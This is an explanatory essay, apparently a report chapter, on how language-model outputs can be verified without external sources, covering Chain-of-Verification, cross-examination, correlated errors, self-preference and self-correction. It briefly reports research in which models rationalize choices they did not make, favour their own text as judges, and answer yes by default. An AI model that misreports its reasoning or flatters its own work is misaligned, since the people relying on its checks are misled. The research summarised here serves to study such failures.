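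If the revision added no new names, the two-step form kept 64% of the true ones, which is close to the 70% of birthplaces the model could recall. It also kept 23% of the false names. Random errors in recall would explain few of these, because a wrong birthplace chosen at random would rarely match the city in the original question. Either the model associated these people with the wrong city even without the draft, or the revising step kept names that the new answers contradicted.

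### Open questions and yes-or-no questions

A verification question can put the draft's claim back into the prompt. When asked where John F. Kennedy Jr. was born, ChatGPT correctly answered Washington, D.C., but when asked whether he was born in Boston, it said yes and then named a hospital in Washington. It also gave Fumio Kishida's birthday as 29 July 1957 when asked an open question, but agreed when asked whether it was 27 July.

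In the factored form, Dhuliawala and colleagues measured a precision on the category lists of 0.22 with open questions and 0.19 with yes-or-no questions. In the joint form, precision was 0.15 with both types, as one would expect if the draft had already revealed the claim. A difference of 0.03 on 55 lists is weak evidence by itself, but it is consistent with Davidson and colleagues' finding that most models lean towards answering yes. Open questions also make chance agreement much less likely, since two guesses at a birthday match only about once in 365 times.

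Open questions can lead a verifier to reject true claims, because models can recognise some facts that they cannot recall. With open questions, GPT 5.4 would have rejected half of the true basketball scores from 2013, compared with a fifth when it judged them directly. Open questions are the better choice when a false claim does more harm than a missing true one. A system that has to keep more true claims could add a yes-or-no question, worded once so that yes confirms the claim and once so that yes denies it, to offset the model's tendency to answer yes.

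### Cross-examination

*LM vs LM* (Cohen, Hamri and colleagues, 2023) adapts courtroom cross-examination to check a model's claims. An examiner model generates questions about a claim for the examinee, the model that made it. Given the answers, the examiner can generate follow-up questions, for up to five turns, before it labels the claim correct or incorrect. The same model can fill both roles with different prompts.

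In their example, the claim is that the Greek god of marriage is Hera. The examiner asks who the Greek god of marriage is, who Zeus's wife was and whether Hera had any connection with marriage. The examinee answers that Hymenaeus is the god of marriage and Hera is the goddess, and the examiner rejects the claim.

The most thorough version runs three examinations and rejects a claim that fails at least two of them. The table compares this version with asking "Are you sure?", with GPT-3 in both roles, on four sets of closed-book questions. The figures after checking are calculated from the published rejection rates.

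| Question set | Precision before checking | After "Are you sure?" | After cross-examination | Claims kept after cross-examination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMA | 80% | 83% | 94% | 80% |
| TriviaQA | 74% | 78% | 91% | 78% |
| Natural Questions | 50% | 54% | 78% | 52% |
| PopQA | 44% | 48% | 69% | 51% |

Asking the model "Are you sure?" caught only 18–23% of the false claims, while cross-examination caught 71–78%. Cross-examination also rejected about 5% of the true claims on the two easier sets and 20% on the two harder ones. Each examination averaged between six and seven questions, and the full method runs three examinations.

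Cross-examination works fairly well even though the examinee answers with its claim in its context, but the failures suggest that hiding the claim might still help. In a sample of 96 examinations, about 80% of those where the examiner accepted a false claim included wrong answers from the examinee. For example, GPT-3 or ChatGPT claimed that an octahedron has eight vertices (it has six), and repeated the number when the examiner asked. Cohen and colleagues suggest that the model has stored false facts that agree with one another. The examinee could equally have made up answers to fit the claim in its context, as in snowballing. Hiding the claim would distinguish the two explanations, but the experiment did not include this condition.

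The paper also tested cross-examination on falsehoods that GPT-3 wrote on request, such as that Wanlockhead, a Scottish village, is the highest village in France. Cross-examination caught 76–99% of these. On three of the four sets, it caught a larger share of them than of GPT-3's genuine errors. A developer who tests a verifier only on deliberate falsehoods will probably overestimate how well it catches genuine errors.

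### Evidence from newer models

More recent experiments address hiding the draft, but not Chain-of-Verification itself. The most direct is in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025). Models chose between two latitudes for a city, then received a second prompt that either showed their first answer or replaced it with "xx". The second prompt also contained advice, supposedly from another model, that agreed with the first answer, disagreed with it or was blank.

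Gemma 3 12B changed its answer 32.5% of the time when its first answer was hidden and 13.1% when it was visible. With a visible answer and no opposing advice, it never changed its answer. GPT-4o and o1-preview, an early reasoning model, also favoured answers they could see. The changes were not necessarily improvements, and many probably came from random sampling. But such variation is a useful sign of doubt for a verifier, and showing the model its first answer suppressed it.

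Text in the prompt can determine a model's answer even when the choice is arbitrary. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) describes a game in which a model had to "secretly choose" one of ten options. In continuations that began before any choice appeared in the text, its answers ranged across all ten. Once the model had written down a choice, it preferred that option in about 99% of continuations. Sticking to a choice is correct in this game, but a guessed date in a draft influences a verifier in the same way. The paper adds that a later explanation can rationalize a choice it did not cause. Asking a generator to justify its claim is therefore a poor substitute for asking about the fact afresh.

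Models also tend to correct an error less often when it appears in their own reply than when it appears in the user's message. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, tested this by placing identical errors in each position. The "blind spot" is the relative drop in the correction rate when the error is in the model's reply, so a model that corrects 80% of errors in the user's message and 28% in its own reply has a blind spot of 65%. The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open models without reasoning training, on mostly mathematical tasks, and was 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) points out that earlier methods for improving self-correction do not formally explain why writing a token makes a model worse at detecting the error in it.

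Attributing the draft to someone else is therefore easy, but it may not help much with factual errors. When Tsui attributed models' own naturally occurring mistakes, in mathematics and on factual questions, to the user, the models caught only 4.3–10.8% of them. The planted errors were often trivial, such as 1 + 1 = 3, whereas a model tends to find its own factual errors plausible.

Reasoning models may revisit their mistakes more readily. Tsui found that words such as "Wait" and "However" are common in the text used to train reasoning models and rare in ordinary training conversations. Adding "Wait" after a planted error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% without any training. But *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) lists repeating the same flaw among the typical failures of these models. The survey also reports growing but disputed evidence that they hallucinate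 more than other models. In *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) reviewed 58 sources and found no comparison under matched conditions in which a specific intervention both improved reasoning and made facts less reliable.

False text in a prompt can mislead stronger models too. *PHRBench* (2026) added either a true or a false background statement to questions about science and programming. On average, 18 models were 7.7 percentage points less accurate with the false statement than with the true one. GPT-5.2 had the largest drop, from 61.6% to 44.7%. In the Qwen3 family, the drop grew from 2.2 points for the 8B model to 10.8 for the 235B model. Some of this difference may come from losing a helpful true statement rather than from being misled. The researchers also supplied the false statements instead of taking them from the models' own drafts, so the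 result supports hiding a draft only indirectly.

### Arranging the prompts

These results support hiding the draft from the step that recalls facts and showing it only to the steps that need it. The planning step needs the draft to decide what to ask, and the comparison step needs it to detect disagreements. Comparison is mostly reading, so it depends less on the model's memory than recall does.

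The recall step should run in a new conversation that omits both the draft and the generator's reasoning, since the reasoning usually contains the draft answer. Altinisik and colleagues train a model to answer, question itself, answer again and compare in a single output, so the first answer is still in the context when the model answers again. The questions must not reveal the claim either. For example, "Why did Clinton's family leave New York after she was born?" repeats the error that "Where was Clinton born?" was meant to test. A simple program could check each question for the disputed name or date before the model answers it.

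If the draft contains just one fact, the open verification question may be nearly identical to the user's question. Chain-of-Verification then asks nearly the same question twice, and a system that always selects the most likely token needs a different wording to give an independent answer. Kalai and colleagues used this arrangement with stronger models in their consistency check, which compares two independent answers. They did not test letting the second attempt see the first, so it is unknown how much hiding the first answer contributed to the gain in precision.

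The comparing step can also give too much weight to a disagreement. Dhuliawala and colleagues introduced the new answers with "From another source", although they came from the same model. Kumaran and colleagues found that models reacted more strongly to advice that contradicted them than to advice that agreed. Gemma changed a visible answer only when the advice opposed it, so its average change rate of 13.1% implies a rate of about 39% in those cases. A comparison prompt should therefore ask whether the two answers agree and leave open which is right. If the model repeats the same false answer without seeing the draft, the comparison will miss the error.

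## Errors the verifier shares with the generator

Hiding the draft prevents the verifier from copying a false claim. The verifier may still accept the claim, because it runs on the same weights as the generator, or on weights trained on largely the same text. The more often this happens, the less a verifier stage can raise precision.

### What independence means

Suppose a claim is false. The verifier's errors are independent of the generator's if the verifier is equally likely to accept the claim whether or not the generator made it:

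P(accept | false, made by the generator) = P(accept | false)

The left side is *f* in the filtering formula. If it is larger than the right side, the verifier and the generator share errors. The model that confuses two people's birthdays is an extreme case. Its verifier accepts only one of the 364 false dates, so the right side is about 0.3%. But whenever the generator is wrong, it states that date, so the left side is 100%.

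The right side depends on which false claims go into it. Randomly chosen dates are too easy to reject, so a fairer comparison uses wrong answers that other models give to the same question. Independence also doesn't make a verifier good, since a verifier that accepts every claim filters nothing even though its errors are perfectly independent of the generator's.

Errors can coincide for at least four reasons:

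| Source of dependence | Example with a false birthday | What can reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| The same gap in knowledge | Neither call has the date, so the verifier has no reason to reject 3 July | Recalling the date afresh and comparing |
| The same learned falsehood | Training taught both calls that the date is 3 July | A model that learned something else, or an outside source |
| Sight of the same text | The verifier would have answered 15 June, but reads 3 July in the draft | Hiding the draft |
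| Preference for one's own style | The verifier favours the sentence because it resembles its own writing | Judging the bare claim, or using another model |

When the generator and verifier both lack a fact, such as a date, this is mainly a problem if the verifier judges the claim directly. A falsehood that both have learned also passes when the verifier has to supply the date itself.

### Running the verifier again

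In the earlier example, the generator gave 60 correct and 40 false answers, and the verifier passed 54 of the correct answers and 12 of the false ones. Suppose that 9 of the 40 false answers are learned falsehoods, which always pass, and the other 31 are confabulations, of which 3 passed. Suppose also that a second pass has the same acceptance rates and is independent of the first except on the learned falsehoods. It keeps 90% of the 54 correct answers, or 48.6 on average. It also keeps all 9 learned falsehoods and about a tenth of the 3 remaining confabulations, which leaves about 9.3 false answers. Precision rises only from 0.82 to 0.84.

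The table continues this for four passes and compares it with a case in which every false answer has an independent 30% chance of passing each time.

| Passes | Correct answers left | False left, all independent | Precision | False left, 9 learned | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54 | 12 | 0.82 | 12 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 48.6 | 3.6 | 0.93 | 9.3 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 43.7 | 1.1 | 0.98 | 9.0 | 0.83 |
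| 4 | 39.4 | 0.3 | 0.99 | 9.0 | 0.81 |

When some of the errors are learned falsehoods, a third pass lowers precision because it has almost no confabulations left to remove but still discards correct answers. Two thirds of the answers the second pass withholds are correct, so even that pass improves the score only if the confidence target is above 67%. In practice, repeating the check with the same prompt would probably have less effect than these figures suggest, because an answer that passed once is likely to pass again whether it is true or false.

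Learned falsehoods do not always pass the verifier. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) studied errors that a model repeated in all 15 sampled answers. Semantic entropy was useless against them almost by definition, because it measures how much the answers vary in meaning. Its AUROCs were 0.36 to 0.54 across four models and two question sets, compared with 0.82 to 0.92 for errors that varied. But P(True), the model's own verdict on its answer, still scored between 0.53 and 0.75, so for some models it was a usable signal even on these repeated errors. Some of the errors may not be learned falsehoods, because the researchers sampled at a temperature of 0.5, at which a guess with one strong favourite will also come out the same every time.

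On a set of science questions, larger Qwen and Llama models made far fewer varying errors than smaller ones, but about as many repeated errors or slightly more. If this holds for current models, the share of errors that a second pass can remove is shrinking.

### Preference for one's own text

*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) tested whether Llama 2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 favour their own summaries of news articles from two datasets. Each model chose between its own summary and one by another model or a person, without being told who wrote which. The researchers showed each pair in both orders, because swapping the order reversed GPT-4's choice 25% of the time and Llama 2's 89% of the time. All three models favoured their own summaries, most strongly over the human ones. GPT-4 could also pick out its own text with 73.5% accuracy.

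To test whether recognition causes the preference, the researchers trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own summaries, using 500 articles. Accuracy rose above 90%, and the better a model recognised its own summaries, the more it preferred them. The researchers also labelled each summary with its author's name, then swapped the labels. On one dataset, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 switched to the summary labelled as their own, but the swap had no clear effect on the other dataset.

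These experiments measured preferences among summaries, and a model may choose its own wrong answer simply because the question is too hard for it to judge. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) controls for this by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. If the judge favours both equally over the better answer, authorship does not affect its choice. This is close to the comparison that the definition of independence requires.

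About half of the results from four earlier studies, including that of Panickssery and colleagues, lost statistical significance when rerun with this control. On a reading-comprehension test, Llama 3.1 8B gave its own wrong answers an average probability of 33.5%, which was 7.6 percentage points less than it gave other models' wrong answers, so the 33.5% does not show self-preference. On open-ended instructions, however, Gemma 2 9B still favoured its own inferior answers by 22.9 points more than those of other models. Some of the remaining preference may come from shared belief rather than style, since a model that has learned a falsehood will prefer it to a different wrong answer.

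Results for newer models are similar. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) compared the raw scores that ten judges gave to their own and other models' text. GPT-5.5, Kimi K2.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 scored their own text significantly higher, while Grok 4.3 and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B scored theirs significantly lower. The apparent self-preference disappeared once the researchers controlled for other differences.

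Self-preference therefore seems a minor problem for a verifier of facts, and an avoidable one, since hiding the draft also hides the generator's style.

### Do different models make the same mistakes?

Using a different model as the verifier would solve the problem of learned falsehoods if models learned different falsehoods. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested whether they do in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, using existing answers to multiple-choice questions from 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard and 71 on Helm, Stanford's benchmark collection. For each pair of models, they counted how often the two picked the same wrong option on questions both got wrong.

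When both models in a pair got a Helm question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, while random picks would agree a third of the time. On the Hugging Face questions, which mostly have ten options, they agreed 42% of the time, against 13% for random picks. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often, but so did accurate models, even when they had neither in common. The most puzzling pair was Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3, which gave the same wrong answer 99.9% of the time despite having no publicly stated connection.

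The 60% is not the share of false answers that a different verifier would accept, because it leaves out the questions that the verifier gets right. For a verifier that recalls its own answer and compares,

*f* = P(verifier also wrong | generator wrong) × P(same wrong answer | both wrong)

If the verifier can answer half of the questions the generator fails, and the two agree on 60% of the rest, *f* is 0.3. Multiple choice probably also inflates the agreement rate, because every model sees the same tempting wrong answers. Tan and colleagues compared free-text answers and found much less overlap. Llama-3.1-70B repeated the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B repeated an error every time. That figure is low partly because the Llama model is five times as large and knows more of the answers, and partly because an error had to appear in every sample to count.

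The finding about accurate models has held up with newer ones. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two responses to a prompt. On 400 pairs from a standard test, they were right 91–93% of the time, but erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The average correlation between their errors was 0.56 on a scale where 0 means none. Judges from different companies had errors about as correlated as those of three Gemini models, 0.42 against 0.40. (On stored facts, Davidson and colleagues likewise found that GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash failed together on share prices at over twice the chance rate.)

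At such high accuracy, mistakes in the answer key could account for part of the correlation, because good judges will all be marked wrong on a question whose key is wrong. Even so, choosing a verifier from another company does not guarantee independent errors.

### A different model as verifier

In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) used 37 models and nine sets of problems to compare how well models check their own solutions, those of models in the same family and those of models from other families. They measured the gain from verification as the share of accepted answers that were correct minus the generator's accuracy. The gain was smallest when models checked their own answers and largest when they checked those of another family. More accurate models were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or their own family, and slightly less likely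 to accept wrong answers from other families.

The problems were mostly in mathematics, logic and science. The comparison also mixes two effects, because a strong model checking other families' work is checking many weaker models and can catch their errors simply by being better at the problem. Song and colleagues found the same pattern with separate generators and verifiers. The gap was larger for stronger verifiers and smaller for stronger generators.

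One experiment by Tan and colleagues separates the effect of using a different model as the verifier from the effect of using a stronger one. They trained probes to detect repeated errors in Qwen2.5-7B's answers to science questions, using either that model's activations or those of a second model reading the same answer. The probe trained on Qwen2.5-7B's own activations had an AUROC of 0.825.

| Second model | Its probe alone | Both probes combined |
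|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.813 | 0.836 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.813 | 0.845 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.869 | 0.869 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.874 | 0.879 |

Changing the model family adds about 0.01 and moving from a small model to a large one adds about 0.03, so most of the improvement comes from strength. Using a different family still has some value by itself, since a small model from another family helps even though its probe is worse than the generator's own. These figures are for trained probes on one set of questions, and a verifier that works by prompting might behave differently.

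In the 100-question example, having a different but equally capable model make the second pass can raise precision. If that model shares three of the nine learned falsehoods and treats the other six like ordinary confabulations, it leaves 48.6 correct answers and 3.9 false ones. Precision is then 0.93, compared with 0.84 when the original model makes both passes. If it shares six of the nine, precision is 0.88.

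A verifier stronger than the generator improves results by adding knowledge the generator lacks. The argument that a second pass adds no information about the world assumes that both passes use the same weights, so it does not apply when the verifier is a different model. Such a system is still closed-book, in that it consults no documents, search engine or database. However, its improvement is little evidence that a model can check itself, and the natural comparison is with the stronger model answering the question directly. A developer might still prefer a weak generator with a strong verifier, because a verdict takes fewer tokens than a full answer and because the stronger model may recognise facts that it cannot recall. However, privacy rules or a phone's limited memory may rule out a second model.

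A verifier weaker than the generator can reject correct answers. Kim and colleagues used some models' answers as the key for grading others. Each grader overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, because it marked shared errors as correct. It understated the accuracy of stronger models, because it marked their correct answers wrong when its own answer was wrong. As a filter, a weaker verifier would therefore discard some of a strong generator's most valuable answers.

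### Agreement among several models

Some systems poll several models and trust the majority. How much this is worth depends on the average correlation ρ between their errors. The effective number of independent votes among *k* models is

*n* = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)ρ)

With ρ = 0.56, the three frontier judges in Hossain and colleagues' test are equivalent to about 1.4 independent votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation would bring *n* closer to 1/ρ, or about 1.8, but never to two.

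Kohli (2026, *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*) applied the formula to nine models from seven families. The models labelled whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. Their average correlation was 0.39, so the nine amounted to 2.2 independent votes. The majority was right on 72.0% of 1,000 items, and the best single model on 71.8%. All nine agreed on 319 items and were right on 90.9% of them. Nine independent models with the same individual accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time when they all agreed.

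When all nine votes agreed, the odds that the label was correct were 10 to 1, compared with about 2.6 to 1 overall. Unanimity was therefore informative, but far less than one would expect from nine votes. Kohli treated the majority view of 100 people as the correct label and deliberately included many items on which people disagreed, so some of the shared "errors" may be defensible readings.

In *JuryProbe*, Zhou and Lin (2026) come closer to testing closed-book fact-checking. They took true claims from a fact-checking dataset, made false versions by changing a number or swapping a name for a plausible alternative, and had three small models judge both versions without sources. The results can be read as *s*, the share of true claims accepted, and *f*, the share of false claims accepted. Precision here assumes equal numbers of true and false claims.

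| Change and rule | *s* | *f* | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers, two of three accept | 58% | 43% | 0.58 |
| Numbers, all three accept | 27% | 20% | 0.58 |
| Names, two of three accept | 64% | 12% | 0.84 |
| Names, all three accept | 39% | 4% | 0.92 |

Requiring unanimity made the panel more selective about names, but for numbers it more than halved the true claims that passed without improving precision. Three larger models, with 27 to 72 billion parameters, unanimously accepted 21 of 190 false scientific claims, compared with 10 for the small panel. A rule that sends only disputed claims for further checking would miss all of these false claims.

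Mixing strong and weak judges makes their errors more independent, but not necessarily rarer. In Hossain and colleagues' test, adding five small open models to six frontier models doubled the effective number of independent votes from 1.9 to 3.8. The full panel's majority vote was right on 91.5% of pairs, slightly below the 93.3% for the three strongest judges alone.

In multi-agent debate, models read one another's answers and arguments before giving a final answer. Their agreement is then weaker evidence than agreement among answers given independently, because every model has read the same text. The models Kumaran and colleagues tested often changed their answers when advice attributed to another model contradicted them, so a debate can produce consensus even when no model has learned the fact. A system that treats agreement as a sign of truth should record each model's answer before the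 debate starts.

### A common misconception

Suppose many websites in the training data misstate how long customers have to return goods under some country's law, and few give the correct period. The generator states the wrong period every time, so repeated sampling doesn't reveal the error, and a verifier that recalls the period afresh gives the same wrong answer. Indirect questions about the law may also fail to expose the error, since the same websites will have supplied details consistent with the wrong period.

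A different model used as the verifier has probably been trained on the same websites as the generator. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) gave 15 models multiple-choice questions and found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote was right on 84.3% of the questions, less than the best single model's 90.5%. In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), all 37 models failed the same 160 of more than 12,000 questions. On one of these, all 37 chose the same wrong answer, and on six more, 36 did. Errors in the answer key could also produce this agreement.

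At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the Colombian questions. So some other model had the correct answer to about five sixths of the questions that the best model got wrong, although a few of those will be lucky guesses. It is hard to know which dissenting model to believe, but a verifier that can abstain doesn't have to know, since it can withhold the answer when other models disagree. With 15 models, though, at least one will disagree on many questions that the best model gets right.

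Well-known myths are easier to catch because the training text also contains corrections. A model may then accept both the myth and the correction, as Davidson and colleagues' models accepted both old and new facts after an update. Asking the verifier to judge each of two incompatible answers can reveal this conflict, but only if the verifier is given the rival answer. Resampling a model that always repeats the myth will not produce one.

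### A plausible biography

Suppose a user asks about an obscure engineer who has an Italian name but was born in Argentina. The model has no information about him and writes that he was an Italian civil engineer, born in 1931, who studied in Turin. A verifier checking this answer lacks the same information, so it has no basis for rejecting it. Zhou and Lin's panel accepted 43% of altered numbers in claims about much better-documented subjects.

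Open questions do better, but not equally well for every claim. Suppose the model knows only a person's name and profession, and gives a probability of 80% to Italian nationality, 25% to a university in Turin and 5% to birth in 1931. If the draft states all three, fresh answers will match it at those rates. The check will usually remove the year and the city and leave the nationality, which is just as much a guess. If the nationality is wrong, no website needs to have stated it, because both calls infer it from the name. A different model would probably make the same inference, so changing the verifier helps less here than with a falsehood that only one of the models learned.

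The verifier should therefore judge the claims about one person together. If the year and the city both fail, the model probably has no information about this engineer, which is a good reason to withhold the nationality too. Another possible safeguard is to ask the same questions about an invented engineer with a similar name. If the model answers "Italian" just as often, the agreement comes from the name and is not evidence of the real engineer's nationality.

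## Rewriting, withholding and training a model to withhold

When a verifier flags a claim as doubtful, the system can omit the claim or replace it. Omitting it works as long as the verifier flags false claims more often than true ones. Replacing it also requires a true replacement, and a model that invented an engineer's birth year will probably invent the replacement year too. Much of the dispute over whether language models can correct themselves comes from treating the ability to detect false claims and the ability to supply true ones as the same.

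### The self-correction objection

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, tested whether models can correct their own answers, and asked why a model that can do so would not give the correct answer in the first place. Each model answered a question, reviewed its answer for problems, and answered again with the review in the prompt, for up to two rounds. The questions came from GSM8K (school mathematics), CommonSenseQA (multiple choice) and HotpotQA (questions that each combine several facts). The 100 HotpotQA questions were closed-book.

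Earlier studies had reported large gains from this procedure, but they used an oracle, a program that holds the answer key and stops the process as soon as the answer is right. Huang and colleagues ran the procedure with and without the oracle. The last column is calculated from their results.

| Model and questions | First answer correct | After two rounds, no oracle | With oracle | Errors repaired with oracle |
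|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 74.7% | 84.3% | 35% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 41.8% | 89.7% | 57% |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26% | 25% | 29% | 4% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 89.0% | 97.5% | 44% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 80.0% | 85.5% | 19% |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49% | 43% | 59% | 20% |

Without the oracle, accuracy fell in all six cases. On GSM8K, for example, GPT-3.5 changed correct answers to wrong ones more often than the reverse. Huang and colleagues conclude that models cannot properly judge whether their reasoning is correct.

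The oracle results are more informative about replacement. An oracle detects every error, so any error that remains is a failure to find the right answer. On the closed-book questions, GPT-3.5 repaired 3 of its 74 errors and GPT-4 repaired 10 of 51. The 57% repaired on CommonSenseQA is close to what guessing would achieve. With five options, a program that ruled out each rejected option and guessed among the rest would repair half of the errors in two rounds. On HotpotQA, rewriting left GPT-4 with 59 correct answers and 41 wrong ones. If the oracle had withheld the wrong answers instead, 49 correct answers and no wrong ones would have remained.

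The experiment is weaker evidence against detection, because final accuracy depends both on which answers the model doubted and on what it wrote instead, and abstaining earned no credit. The HotpotQA sample is also small, so Huang and colleagues left it out of their analysis of changed answers. GPT-4's drop on it amounts to six questions.

Huang and colleagues make two other criticisms that apply to any verifier stage. First, a second pass should be compared with other uses of the same computation. On GSM8K, three copies of ChatGPT that debated for two rounds produced nine responses and reached 83.0% accuracy, while a majority vote over nine independent responses reached 88.2%. Second, the first prompt should be as good as the second. On a task that requires writing a sentence with given words, an earlier study reported that self-correction raised the score from 44.0% to 67.0%. When Huang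 and colleagues wrote a clearer first prompt, the first attempt scored 81.8% and self-correction lowered the score to 75.1%. Likewise, a developer should tell the generator to abstain when unsure before crediting a verifier with an improvement.

### False alarms and failed repairs

Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, surveyed research up to May 2024 and found no convincing case of a model correcting its own answers through prompting alone in general tasks. Many reported successes relied on an answer key or a needlessly weak first prompt. They make an exception for tasks whose answers split into easily checked parts, such as the lists in Chain-of-Verification.

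Kamoi and colleagues argue that feedback is the bottleneck, because models can improve an answer when the feedback is reliable but struggle to produce such feedback themselves. This fits the studies they cite, but much of the reliable feedback came from code interpreters and search engines, which can show what went wrong or supply the missing fact. The HotpotQA oracle indicated only whether an answer was correct, and GPT-3.5 still failed to repair 71 of 74 errors. Better detection alone would therefore not make rewriting work for stored facts.

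Later tests better separate detecting errors from correcting them. *MatSciBench* (2025) gave materials science problems to five models without extended reasoning. Self-correction made 342 answers worse and 233 better. In 69.6% of the cases where a correct answer became wrong, the model had criticised something that was right, which is a failure of detection. Of the wrong answers that stayed wrong, the models repeated 56.1% and replaced 28.1% with a different wrong answer. Where they replaced the answer, withholding it would have been the right response to the same doubt.

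*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) measured error detection and correction separately. GPT-3.5 detected 81.5% of its errors but corrected only 26.8%, while a Claude model detected 10.1% and corrected 29.1%. A model can apparently fix an error without detecting it, by solving the problem again. The detection rates are of little use for judging a verifier without knowing how often it flags correct answers as wrong.

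Whether revising an answer helps depends heavily on how easily the model can check it. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) had five models revise their answers to logic puzzles, whose solutions are straightforward to check, and to multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge and reasoning. "Spoiled" answers went from correct to wrong, and "repaired" ones from wrong to correct. All figures are percentages of the questions in each set.

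| Model | Puzzles: correct at first | Spoiled, repaired | Exam: correct at first | Spoiled, repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 34.6 | 2.1, 32.5 | 9.5 | 6.0, 9.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6 | 0.0, 17.9 | 11.0 | 8.5, 11.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.6 | 0.4, 14.5 | 13.5 | 8.5, 15.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 60.7 | 0.4, 22.6 | 16.5 | 8.5, 15.5 |
| Gemini Pro (3 for puzzles, 2.5 for exam) | 97.0 | 0.0, 3.0 | 34.2 | 9.3, 10.6 |

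On the puzzles, the models corrected many wrong answers and changed hardly any correct answers to wrong ones. On the exam, every model except Gemini Pro changed more than half of its correct answers to wrong ones. Accuracy still rose, but the exam's makers had selected questions that earlier leading models failed. First answers are therefore wrong unusually often, so switching to another option can raise accuracy even if the model cannot tell which answers are wrong. A question about a birth year is more like the exam than the puzzles, because nothing in the question lets the model check its answer.

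### Reasoning models

Models trained to reason at length often reconsider their answers unprompted. *First Try Matters* (2025) examined what such models wrote after their first candidate answer. Most of the later reflections reaffirmed the existing answer, and usually fewer than 2% changed a wrong answer to a correct one. The models also reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones. Long reasoning is therefore poor evidence that a model has checked its answer.

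Extra rounds of correction add little for strong models. Gemini Pro gained about one percentage point on the exam, and *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) reports marginal gains for DeepSeek-V3. It says the gains are small because reasoning models already have correction built in, but DeepSeek-V3 is not a dedicated reasoning model. For two models that are, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, it reports accuracy only without added correction.

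These tests mostly concern reasoning, not recall. The closest evidence on facts is the SimpleQA experiment by Kalai and colleagues, in which withholding inconsistent answers removed many errors, while choosing the better of two answers barely raised accuracy. The self-correction objection therefore largely holds for replacing factual answers, but not for withholding them.

### Why withholding requires less

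In the 100-question example, the verifier doubts 6 of the 60 correct answers and 28 of the 40 false ones. Suppose the system now rewrites all 34. If rewriting turns a share *r* of the doubted false answers into correct ones and a share *h* of the doubted correct answers into false ones, the number of correct answers changes by

28*r* − 6*h*

If rewriting spoils all six doubted correct answers, *r* has to exceed 21% to increase the number of correct answers. GPT-4 reached 20% on HotpotQA with an oracle and two attempts. At that rate, the system still has about 60 correct and 40 false answers after rewriting. With a penalty of 3 for each wrong answer, it scores about −62, compared with 18 if it withholds the same 34 answers instead.

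Sending the rewritten answers through the verifier again does not make the method work. At the same acceptance rates as before, about 5 of the correct rewrites and 8.5 of the false ones would pass. Only 37% of these added answers would be correct, so a system with a confidence target of 50% should leave them out.

Rewriting is still worthwhile when the question contains what is needed to work out the answer, as with a miscounted letter or a sum. For recalled facts, the safest rewrite makes the claim weaker. If ten fresh answers to a question about someone's birth range from 1931 to 1938, none of the years deserves much trust, but all ten support "the 1930s". The new claim follows from each of the answers the model has already given, so it adds no further guess. (It can still be false if all ten guesses rest on the same mistaken belief.)

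### What silence costs

Withholding discards some correct answers, especially about obscure subjects, where models are usually less certain. Someone asking about a minor artist or a rare disease will therefore get no answer more often than someone asking about Einstein, even though the first person may have fewer other places to look.

A the same threshold also applies to every reader, though some need more certainty than others. Suppose the system withholds any answer with confidence below 75% and has one at 60%. A historian who can check an archive would want it as a lead, while a pharmacist filling a prescription should not act on it. "Possibly 1934, but I'm not sure" is more useful to the historian than "I don't know", and a similar warning does the pharmacist no harm if they take it seriously. But people may overlook such warnings, and if every sentence in a long answer carries one,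 the reader can't tell which sentences to doubt.

In a longer text, an omission can mislead. If a verifier removes a doubtful entry from a list of a drug's side effects, the remaining list may look complete. The system should then say that it left something out, or decline to give the list when omitting an item could cause serious harm.

### Teaching a model to check itself

A developer with access to a model's weights can train the model to abstain. The simplest method is to collect questions the model gets wrong and train it to answer "I don't know" to them. This usually removes many correct answers as well, because the model learns to refuse without learning to identify which questions it would get wrong.

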